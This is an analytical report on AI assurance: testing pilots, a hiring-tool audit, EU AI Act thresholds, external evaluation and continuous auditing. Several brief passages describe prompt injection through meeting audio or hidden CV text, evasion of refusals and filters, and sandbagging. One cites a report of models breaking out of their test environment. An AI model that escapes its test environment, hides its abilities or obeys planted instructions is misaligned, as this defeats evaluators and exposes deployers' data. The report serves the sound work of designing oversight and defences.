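Singapore has tried third-party testing of whole applications on a small scale. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began pairing 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes their work on applications that included an airport chatbot, a hospital's summariser of medical reports and a tool for screening job candidates. Almost all the applications were already in use, and 12 had a human in the loop.

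Each organisation picked the risks that mattered most to it, then worked out with its tester how to measure them. Fifteen of the 17 were concerned about inaccuracy. Unfair bias came up five times, no more often than damage to the organisation's own reputation, which suggests that deployers who choose the risks may give harm to themselves as much weight as harm to others. For the candidate-screening tool, the tester calculated impact ratios by sex and race, the measure New York City requires.

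Only five of the tests used ready-made benchmarks. The others needed data made for the specific use, and 13 of the 17 teams had trouble finding or generating it. The report uses a colonoscopy summary to show why general measures fall short. A standard quality score might weigh every fact equally, but a summary that omits the number of polyps could be useless. At Changi General Hospital, the tester, Softserve, checked both the facts that the software extracted and its final recommendation. Softserve then ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree, which helped show where an error had occurred.

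Many of the teams spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks, and most ran a few hundred test cases. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. An application that passes 300 representative tests without a failure could plausibly fail 1% of the time, which would mean 500 failures a year at a hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year. A failure that occurs 0.01% of the time has only a 63% chance of appearing even once in 10,000 independent prompts, and raising that chance to 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrongly says that about 10,000 prompts would catch such a failure with 99.99% confidence.

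The pilot shows that outsiders can design a test for a particular use within weeks. Because the organisers did not ask to see the test results, it does not show whether any of the 17 applications was safe or whether the tests predicted later problems. The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. According to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each engagement now lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, but passing the tests does not bring regulatory approval.

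### The NIST ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has combined several kinds of test to learn about the performance and effects of AI applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), according to the 2025 paper of the same name by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The applications planned trips or meals, or discussed television series without giving away the plot.

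Each application was tested with scripted prompts, then by red teamers who tried to make it break its rules, then by ordinary users with a realistic task. Trained annotators labelled the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 and published three examples. A higher score means the application was less valid and reliable.

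| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV companion | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because each did a different task. Within each row, though, the tests gave clearly different results. The scripted prompts made the travel planner and the TV companion look safer than people found them, and made the meal planner look much worse. Each application's overall score is the highest of its three test scores. Averaging them would have lowered the meal planner's score from 6.30 to 4.16, so the choice of formula can matter as much as the tests.

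The ordinary users were not necessarily right. In their conversations with the meal planner, the users' own answers produced a risk score of 2.03, while the annotators' labels produced 3.56. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Branching Out* that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed in the scripted test, or that the prompts may have been unrealistic. A person with an allergy might well be happy with a recipe that contains a hidden allergen. With the TV companion, by contrast, users were less satisfied than the annotators' labels would suggest.

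Greenberg and colleagues count only 19 ordinary users and 51 red teamers in the pilot, and the script for the meal planner had just eight prompts. The tasks were also stand-ins, with a plot spoiler in place of private or dangerous information. Nobody in the pilot was at risk, so it provides little evidence of how people behave when they are tired, busy or frightened. Its best contribution is the method, and NIST published a manual for running evaluations of this kind in September 2026.

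### An audit of a public employment agency

The most detailed recent evidence from an actual workplace comes from Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, where analysts use the commercial platform TalentClue to find candidates for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The audit followed seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy through the analyst's search and shortlist to the employer's decision.

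Overall, the agency seemed to treat women and men equally. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.77 for people aged 46 to 55. American guidelines treat anything below 0.80 as a warning sign. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Someone may have removed them when cleaning the data, or the service may have failed to reach them. Either way, comparing results for the candidates the platform processed would not have revealed that this group was missing.

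Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, goes too far in concluding that an audit of overall results, like those New York City requires, would have found no discrimination. In 2017 analysts shortlisted around 18% of candidates, and the rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points. That implies an impact ratio of roughly 0.7, which a yearly audit of shortlisting should have caught. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points, but the overall shortlisting rate had also halved, and the audit can't be used to show whether the agency had become fairer. An auditor could also have found most of the other disparities by breaking down the same records by salary, hours and age, without studying all seven stages.

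Following the whole process revealed things that a table of results could not. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency also kept no record of search terms or of the reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. Analysts were involved in every vacancy, but the agency had no way to show how well they checked.

The audit can't show who or what caused the disparities. It had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. One person could also appear in many pairings, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

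### When the deployer has the evidence and the provider does the assessment

In Barcelona, the agency held the shortlist records, while TalentClue held the matching rules and any fairness tests it had run. TalentClue did not share its rules or tests with the agency or the auditors. Neither the agency nor TalentClue could have properly rated the setting's risk alone.

The EU AI Act makes this problem worse for hiring tools because it has providers assess their own products before sale, when they may have no customers to observe. A provider therefore has to base its assessment on an imagined employer. The provider of the CV tool will naturally imagine one that, like the café owner, reads the instructions and reviews every ranking. The retailer then buys a product whose assessment assumed safeguards the retailer doesn't have.

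Some information should reach the provider later, because Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, tell the provider about risks and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Barcelona Activa would have to do this as a public body, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not. The logs record what the software did, but not a recruiter's reasons or whether the person hired did well in the job.

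Contracts could fill some of the gap. The provider could send each employer a small program that calculates shortlisting rates and returns only the totals, so applicants' details stay with the employer. Pooling these totals would especially help small employers, since a café with a dozen applicants has too little data to detect bias by itself. But pooling hides a single employer with bad practices, so the provider should check large customers such as the retailer separately.

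An assurer that can't get evidence from deployers can still reach a useful conclusion if it states its assumptions. The assurer might say that it considers the CV tool suitable for employers whose recruiters read every rejected CV, and that it hasn't assessed any other use. The retailer would know that the conclusion doesn't cover its use of a cut-off score, and could change its process or commission its own assessment.

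## Assessing risk from the underlying model and combining it with the setting

The café owner and the retailer use the CV tool in very different ways, but the same general-purpose model reads the applications for both. An assessor who rates only each employer's setting, however carefully, could miss a fault in that model. The assessor therefore also has to rate model-level risk, which comes from what a model can do or tends to do, whichever product contains it.

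### What the model adds

Some models have dangerous capabilities that a product doesn't need. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on EU enforcement, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. A company that builds a note-taking app on a model with such hacking skills gets those skills too.

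A model can also be unreliable or deceptive. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, lists tendencies such as discriminatory bias, inventing facts, and manipulation or deception (Future of Life Institute's online copy). Deception is a special problem for assessors because a model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

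Safeguards can be weak as well. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers, but users often find ways around both. Users who can download the model can also run it without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

Because many products can share one model, a flaw in that model can affect all of them. Suppose ten employers use different hiring tools, and each tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten contain a model that marks down the same CVs, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Each employer would see the same error rate in both cases, so only someone who compared the tools or tested the model would find out that all ten were rejecting the same qualified people.

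### Training compute as a first filter

The EU AI Act identifies the riskiest models mainly by how much computing was used to train them. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model can pose "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. Developers of models in this category must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

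Training compute is useful as a threshold mainly because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, though it doesn't measure harm. Two people who count the operations should also get roughly the same answer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours an international mechanism for pausing AI development, defends compute thresholds on these grounds but concedes that better training methods will make any fixed threshold out of date.

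The EU's threshold already looks too low for its purpose. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, so it might soon no longer single out the most advanced ones. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶, the figure Illinois and New York use.

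For some specialised models, though, the threshold is too high. ESM3, a protein model, took 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the Commission could still designate it, because the Act also covers models with equivalent capabilities or impact. If the Commission raised the threshold to exclude ordinary chatbots, it would have to make more of these individual decisions, since biological models would fall even further below it.

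Training compute also leaves out everything that happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways a model can become more capable or more widely available without passing a threshold. Users can use more computing for each answer (inference compute), they can connect the model to tools and memory, or a developer can compress its abilities into a small model that runs on a home computer. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or make repeated attempts.

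*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a rough correction, which adds the two kinds of compute on a logarithmic scale:

score = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × log₁₀(inference compute)

The weights a and b measure how much each kind of compute improves performance. If they are equal, a developer could use 100 times less compute in training and 100 times more for each answer, and the score would stay the same. The score is a better estimate of what a model can do, but it's harder to use in a law. The company that builds a product often chooses how long the model reasons, so two products that contain the same model could have different scores.

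Regulators also have to take developers' figures largely on trust because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no one has set up an independent technical check of reported training compute. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds work as a pre-screen and not as a whole system of regulation, which seems right. A regulator can use a threshold to choose which models to test for hacking or weapons knowledge, but not to decide whether the CV tool marks down people with career breaks, since a small model can do that as easily as a large one.

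### Capability tests and company-wide thresholds

A capability test measures more directly what a regulator wants to know. The Code calls for developers to define risk tiers for each major danger, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and to include at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. A developer might set one tier at the point where a model helps an amateur complete a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The developer could then have amateurs attempt the step with and without the model.

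Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A model that fails to break into a computer when it has one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and a programming environment. The Code therefore says that testers should match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and give it tools like those it will have in real use.

Even a good test covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, as OpenAI found when its release tests for GPT-4o had no measure of sycophancy. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the main trigger for regulation. But compute is worse in this respect, because it doesn't identify any particular danger. It makes more sense to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide how to rate them.

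Legislators can also set a threshold for the whole company, as Illinois and New York do with their revenue test, which limits the heaviest duties to companies that can afford them. A duty on the company can cover models that it uses only internally, which a rule about products on the market might miss. But revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with few customers could train a model as capable as a rich competitor's and avoid the audit.

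### External evaluators in the EU Code of Practice

The hardest argument over the Code was about who should run the tests. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft called for the EU's AI Office and suitable third parties to carry out "sufficient independent expert testing" before a company released a systemic-risk model. Industry representatives resisted compulsory outside testing, and the question was still open when the third draft came out in March 2025.

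The final Code, published in July 2025, makes external evaluation the default for companies that sign it, with two exceptions. Under one of them, a company can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model the company knows well. The new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This exception is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already been fully assessed, although the company makes the comparison itself.

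The other exception applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company using this exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how large the allowance should be.

The evaluators need expertise in the relevant danger and good information security, and they must promise to protect confidential material. They test the model, but the company decides whether the results are acceptable. Their work is therefore closer to an evaluation than to an audit, in which an outsider would also judge the company's decision.

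Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They criticise the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. The Code gives a little more guidance than this suggests. It mentions access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. But it qualifies the kinds of access with "as appropriate", so an evaluator who gets less can't easily prove a breach.

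The Code also provides for testing after release. A company should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model, and it can't retaliate against those who follow its rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is one of the few parts of European AI policy that encourages outsiders to keep examining a model once it's on sale, although the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes.

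Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for compulsory external assessment while the Code's drafters were still deciding. They argued that developers who design and mark their own tests have many chances to bias the result, and asked why general-purpose models should not need a check that the EU requires for syringes and boilers. They wanted to exempt a company only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor, and the Code's search exception is now almost identical.

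The boiler comparison is weaker than it looks, because an inspector can raise the pressure in a boiler to an agreed level and see whether it holds, while nobody has agreed how much help with a cyberattack is too much. In practice, few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks, and giving outsiders a version of the model without safeguards creates another way for it to leak. These are good reasons to choose evaluators carefully and control their access, but the point about bias still stands. It applies just as much when standards are vague, because a developer then has more freedom to choose a convenient test.

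Soder and Oueslati also argued that outside assessment would help small companies that build on other firms' models, because they lack the bargaining power to demand evidence from a large supplier. The provider of the CV tool would benefit only if it saw the results. Under the Code, a model's full safety report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The main dangers the summary covers are weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control, so an employer can't learn from it whether the model ranks applicants fairly.

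On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered independent external evaluations, security and monitoring after release (Heaton, 2026, *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office can demand access to a model and test it directly, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office will probably depend on outside evaluators for much of the detailed work.

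### Four ways to misread a good result

An accurate rating of the model can still mislead people about the products that contain it. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of the abstraction error, in which an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole from one part.

*Portfolio blindness* means examining a company's best-known system and overlooking the others. A model supplier might have its public chatbot thoroughly tested while selling the CV company an older model, or a custom version with looser safeguards. Its own staff might use another version with far more access to the supplier's computers. The chatbot's good result would be accurate, but it wouldn't apply to the model the CV company buys or the one the supplier's staff use.

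*Configuration drift* happens when the software around an unchanged model changes, as it did with Claude Code. The supplier might relax a filter, add a search tool, or send some requests to a smaller model at busy times. An assessor can also examine the wrong set-up from the start by testing a trial version that differs from the one on sale.

A product made of safe parts can still be unsafe, which Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety*. Suppose a CV reader only extracts text, and a scheduling assistant sends interview invitations whenever it gets a list of names. Each passes its own tests. If the provider connects them, an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV might be able to send invitations in the company's name. Conversely, strong controls can keep a product fairly safe even if the model inside it has alarming abilities.

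*Boundary mismatch* concerns security. A developer may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store the model exposed. A thief who copied the model could run it without the filters that made it look safe. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

They conclude that auditors should mainly assess the company as a whole. That makes sense for an audit of a large AI developer, but it's too much to ask of someone who assesses a single hospital product. The hospital's assurer can't inspect the developer's data centres, but can ask which version of the model the product uses, what surrounds it, and whether anybody has tested that combination.

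### How tools, permissions and filters change the risk

The risk from a meeting summariser can change a lot while the model stays the same. Suppose an outsider joins a video call and reads out a sentence meant to act as an instruction to the model. The table shows the likely worst result as the provider changes the product.

| What the summariser can do | What the outsider could achieve |
|---|---|
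| Write notes for the person who organised the meeting | False or missing notes |
| Also search the company's files | Confidential details in notes that the outsider may later receive |
| Also send emails without approval | Confidential files sent straight to the outsider |
| Send emails only after a person approves them | The same leak, if the person approves without reading |
| Send emails only through a filter that blocks confidential files | A leak of whatever the filter fails to recognise |

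The model still affects how often the attack works. If it obeys one planted instruction in a hundred, an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would gain very little from succeeding against the version that only writes notes, but one success against the version that sends emails freely could be enough to expose the company's accounts. The provider would do much more good by removing the permission to send emails than by halving the model's error rate.

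### Three rules for combining the ratings

A regulator still needs a way to combine a model rating and a setting rating into an assurance tier, which determines how deeply and how often an independent assessor examines a product. Three simple rules give very different tiers. In the table, 1 is low and 4 is very high, and all scores are illustrative.

The same frontier model runs a meeting summariser with no tools, the CV tool at the large retailer, and a clinic's triage assistant, which asks patients about their symptoms and recommends how urgently they should see a doctor. A second clinic uses a small model that can only sort symptoms by urgency. The frontier model gets a 4 because of its dangerous capabilities, and the small model gets a 1 because it has none. Under the multiplication rule, a score of 1 to 3 means tier 1, 4 to 7 means tier 2, 8 to 11 means tier 3, and 12 or more means tier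 4.

| Product | Model | Setting | Take the higher | Multiply | Assess separately, then test the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser, frontier model | 4 | 1 | Tier 4 | 4, so tier 2 | Model at tier 4, product at tier 1 |
| CV tool, frontier model | 4 | 3 | Tier 4 | 12, so tier 4 | Model at tier 4, product at tier 3 |
| Triage, frontier model | 4 | 4 | Tier 4 | 16, so tier 4 | Model at tier 4, product at tier 4 |
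| Triage, small model | 1 | 4 | Tier 4 | 4, so tier 2 | Model at tier 1, product at tier 4 |

Taking the higher rating is simple and cautious. It gives both triage assistants the close scrutiny they need, but it overburdens the summariser, which would face the same scrutiny as a product that could send a heart-attack patient home. So would every other modest product containing a frontier model. Assessors would spend more time on note-taking apps and might have less for clinics.

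Multiplying the two ratings gives too little protection to patients at the clinic with the small model. The clinic's assistant scores 4, the same as the summariser, because the low rating for its model offsets the high rating for its setting. Moving the boundaries between tiers can't fix this, since products with the same score always fall in the same tier. Multiplying also treats the ratings as quantities, although a setting rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one rated 2.

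The triage example shows another problem with giving the model a single score. The frontier model rates 4 because it could help someone attack a computer network, but it may well recognise a heart attack more reliably than the small model. Multiplication gives the frontier model four times the small model's score, even if it is the safer choice for patients. Dangerous capability and unreliability are different risks, and an assessor should record them separately.

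The remaining rule keeps the two ratings apart. An evaluator examines the frontier model once, in depth, for dangers such as hacking. An assurer examines each product according to its setting, then tests whether the model's weaknesses can cause harm through it. For the summariser, the assurer would plant instructions in transcripts and confirm that the software can't send anything. For the CV tool, it would hide text in CVs and check whether those applicants move up the list. For both triage assistants, it would use cases that doctors had already graded and count the emergencies each assistant missed.

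The table assumes that the products pass these interaction tests. If the summariser gained permission to send emails, the assurer could move it from tier 1 to tier 3. The tests can catch risks that would be missed by simply taking the higher of the model and setting ratings. Taking the higher rating would place a product with a model rated 2 and a setting rated 1 in tier 2, even if the model obeyed planted instructions and the product could email the company's files to anyone.

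The drawback of an interaction test is that it depends on the assurer's discretion. A provider can calculate in advance the result of taking the higher of the model and setting scores, or of multiplying them, but it can't be sure what the test will find. Two assurers might also choose different tests, and providers would be tempted to hire the more lenient one. A regulator could limit this by requiring the same few questions for every product: whether it can act without approval, whether strangers can feed it text, what private data it can reach, and what happens if a filter fails. It could also prevent a good interaction test from lowering the tier that the setting calls for. The extra precision seems worth the uncertainty for products that could seriously hurt someone, but the questions alone would usually be enough for a spelling assistant.

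### The medicines model

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed a similar separation between models and products. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and studied how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and the riskiest class of medical devices. It recommended comparable oversight for foundation models, its term for general-purpose models.

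A developer would have to show that its model was safe before selling it, partly through a third-party audit. A company that built a product on the model for a critical or high-risk area would need another approval for that use. For example, a regulator would approve the frontier model, and a health regulator would approve the triage assistant. Developers would continue to report incidents after sale and would have to restrict or retire a model that proved harmful.

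The institute acknowledged that compliance costs could favour large companies and that regulators might rely too much on industry experts. It also noted that the FDA mostly judges safety in narrow contexts, which is probably the most fundamental problem. A trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. Regulators could assess the model itself for known dangers, such as weapons knowledge, but they could judge whether it works only in a particular product. The scheme would also need a fast way to approve repairs like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o.

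### Assessing a model once for many products

If assessors rate models separately, many providers can reuse the same evidence instead of each paying to produce it. The makers of the summariser, the CV tool and the triage assistant can all use a test of how often a model obeys planted instructions, whereas a test of how it ranks CVs is useful mainly to makers of hiring tools. Even they would have to repeat part of that test with their own instructions and filters. Reuse also means that an error in the shared assessment could affect every product that relies on it.

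Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests what suppliers may need to share so that providers can meet each duty in the EU AI Act. The suggestions include known risks, the scope of any testing, how performance varies between contexts, what might make it worse, and security weaknesses. For an assurer to rely on shared test results, the supplier would also have to disclose:

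- the exact version tested, and a way to confirm that customers receive it
- the filters, tools and reasoning time used in the test
- the failures as well as the averages, with the number of attempts
- who ran the test and what access they had
- changes to the model, before they take effect.

European law guarantees only part of this. Under the Code, developers complete a standard form and normally send the relevant information to companies that build on their models within 14 days of a request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The form covers the model's version, design, intended uses, training data and energy use, but has no category for the results of safety tests.

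Article 25 of the AI Act goes further for high-risk products. Paragraph 4, as amended in July 2026, explicitly includes suppliers of AI models (European Commission, *Article 25*). The supplier and the provider must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt, except general-purpose models.

The provider of the CV tool could still fail to get the evidence. Article 25 doesn't define which information is necessary, and a small software company can't easily negotiate with a supplier that offers everyone the same contract. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but they would be voluntary. In June 2026 the Commission was still developing its guidelines on responsibilities between suppliers and providers, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

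The provider may not even have a contract with the model's developer. Many companies buy access through a cloud service, or build on another firm's product that already contains the model. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of contracts, with each company obtaining what it needs from the one before. This is more practical than asking the CV company to find and negotiate with every supplier, but any company in the chain could fail to pass the evidence on. Schnurr admits that Article 25 largely doesn't cover what happens further up the chain.

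Schnurr also wants suppliers to be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it. Paragraph 4 contains no such opt-out, and adding one by interpretation would favour suppliers. If the big suppliers all excluded high-risk uses, the CV company would have to give up its product or carry on without their help. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, though they aren't responsible for its conclusions.

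Paragraph 2, which covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, already contains an opt-out. If the retailer started using a general office chatbot to reject job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing, duties that the 2026 amendment spelled out. But the original provider owes the retailer none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

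Records are another gap. Providers must keep the logs they control, but if the CV tool reaches the model over the internet, the supplier holds the logs for its own service. The provider might know that an applicant's score changed overnight but have no way to find out why. Suppliers can also cite trade secrets to withhold information. Schnurr suggests that they could show sensitive material to a trusted third party, which would verify it and share only its conclusion. The parties could arrange this by contract, but Article 25 doesn't give an assurer any right to the material.

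The AI Office accepts complaints from companies whose model supplier falls short, as 高 reports. These complaints can cover the developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55, such as documentation and security, but not the written agreement under Article 25. The CV company could therefore complain that the standard form never arrived, but it would need another route if the supplier completed the form and refused to share its bias tests. An assurer without those tests can still test the CV tool from the outside, but it shouldn't assume that a well-known supplier must have tested the model for bias.

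## How continuous assessment runs

After an assurer has tested the CV tool and placed it in an assurance tier, someone has to keep checking whether that conclusion still holds. ETSI's technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. The provider turns its legal and other requirements into measurements, software repeats the measurements at set intervals, and the product's conformity status changes if a result crosses a limit.

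ETSI proposes this method as a way to meet the EU AI Act's duties, but the Act does not require it. ETSI predicts that future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment. Its specification is not a harmonised standard, so a provider who follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

### Turning requirements into measurements

The work starts with scoping, in which the provider collects every requirement that applies to the product. For the CV tool, these might come from the AI Act, discrimination law, a customer's contract and the company's own policies. If they conflict, the law prevails over harmonised standards, and standards prevail over industry practice and internal policy. The provider records the result in a document called a conformity specification.

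The provider then translates that document into tests, a step ETSI calls operationalisation. It chooses quality dimensions, such as accuracy or the avoidance of unwanted bias, and identifies the risks under each. For each risk, it writes a requirement and sets a metric, a method and frequency of measurement, and usually a threshold. For example, the CV company might start from discrimination law and identify the risk that its tool marks down women. It could then require the tool to shortlist women and men at similar rates, and check weekly that the impact ratio is at least 0.80.

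All of this goes into a machine-readable file, the operationalisation specification, which also configures the software that runs the checks. Editing the file changes what the product has to pass, so stakeholders formally approve it before monitoring begins.

The file can also draw on other companies' assessments. The CV tool's checks could automatically query the model supplier's assessment results, so that a failure in the model would show up in the tool's status. ETSI calls this a "chain of assurance". *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the method to general-purpose models, so a supplier could run the same kind of assessment. This would fill part of the information gap between suppliers and providers, but only if suppliers agreed to take part, since a voluntary specification can't require them to.

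### The assessment cycle

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Laws, standards, contracts, company policies | Conformity specification | Provider |
| Operationalisation | Conformity specification, earlier results | Metrics, thresholds, frequencies and methods, in one file | Provider; an outside auditor verifies or accepts them on the third-party path |
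| Evidence gathering | Logs, model files, data samples, test results | Measurement results | Provider, using automated tools |
| Comparison with thresholds | Measurement results | Findings, including any failures | Provider, using automated tools |
| Reporting | Findings | Assessment report with supporting evidence | Provider produces the report; provider, auditor or certification body decides the status |
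| Follow-up | Failures in the report | Corrective action and fresh measurements | Provider |

In a traditional audit, people gather evidence through interviews, observation and document reviews, and may return later to check whether the company has fixed any problems. Under ETSI's method, software gathers the evidence, and the next round of measurements shows whether a fix has worked. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that automation also spares staff from repeated requests for logs and reports.

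Two kinds of trigger start a cycle. Proactive triggers are planned events, such as a weekly check or a product update. Reactive triggers are unplanned events, such as a sudden change in the data, a fall in performance or a security anomaly. The provider assesses each requirement at its own frequency and also runs an assessment every time it deploys a new model. If the CV tool's supplier changed the model without telling anyone, the change would not set off a planned trigger, so the provider would have to notice its effects in the scheduled checks.

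One of the specification's two examples runs its checks daily and the other weekly, although ETSI (2026) announced that the framework would help companies detect non-conformities in real time. These intervals are short enough, since even a daily impact ratio would mostly reflect chance for an employer with ten applicants a day.

A new cycle repeats the existing measurements and doesn't include a review of whether they are still the right ones. Stakeholders review the file again only after a significant change to the system, its data or its requirements. The specification doesn't define "significant", and the law has its own tests for whether a change is significant.

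*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, likewise holds that continuous assurance doesn't mean constantly rerunning every test. It separates ordinary monitoring from scheduled challenges. For the CV tool, a challenge could be submitting CVs with hidden instructions each month to check whether the filter still catches them. ETSI's method allows such tests, but neither of its examples includes one. That is a weakness, because monitoring ordinary applications reveals little about an attack nobody has tried yet.

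### Three paths and the "living certificate"

On the self-assessment path, the provider reviews the assessment report and records the product's status itself. On the third-party path, the provider gives the report and evidence to an independent body, perhaps through an automatic feed, which reaches its own conclusion. On the certification path, an accredited certification body audits a report from either of the other paths and decides whether to issue or revoke a certificate.

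Certification could also become largely automatic. ETSI describes a "living certificate", where the certification body's software continuously reads the provider's evidence and can renew or revoke the certificate based on it. The provider is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially.

A living certificate could solve the problem of a product changing soon after its yearly review. If a new model pushed the CV tool's impact ratio below 0.80, the certificate could lapse within a week. But automatic revocation would suit some products better than others. Recruiters can read CVs themselves for a few days, but a hospital whose sepsis alarm lost its certificate overnight, perhaps because a log file failed to arrive, would have to choose between an uncertified alarm and no alarm. ETSI leaves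 the decision rules to each certification scheme. A sensible scheme would treat missing data differently from a bad result and have a person confirm any revocation that could put patients at risk.

A living certificate also stays up to date only on what the provider measures. If nobody defined a metric for age, the CV tool could discriminate against older applicants for years without losing its certificate.

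### A leak rate that passes

One of ETSI's two worked examples concerns an invented company whose AI assistant summarises customer support tickets and drafts replies. The company requires that no customer names, email addresses or phone numbers appear in readable form in the summaries or system logs. It checks this by scanning the logs and a sample of outputs every week and whenever it deploys a new version, using an AI model to find names and a pattern search to find email addresses and phone numbers.

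The company set a limit of 0.5% on the share of entries in which the scanner detects personal data. The report for July 2025 gives a rate of 0.3%, so the assistant passes and its status is "conformant".

The assistant can pass with some leaks even though the requirement allows none. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that the company's engineers documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. But the metric doesn't separate false alarms from real leaks. In 100,000 entries, a rate of 0.3% means 300 detections, and anywhere from none to all of them could expose a customer's details. The report cites the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the company set the 0.5% allowance itself.

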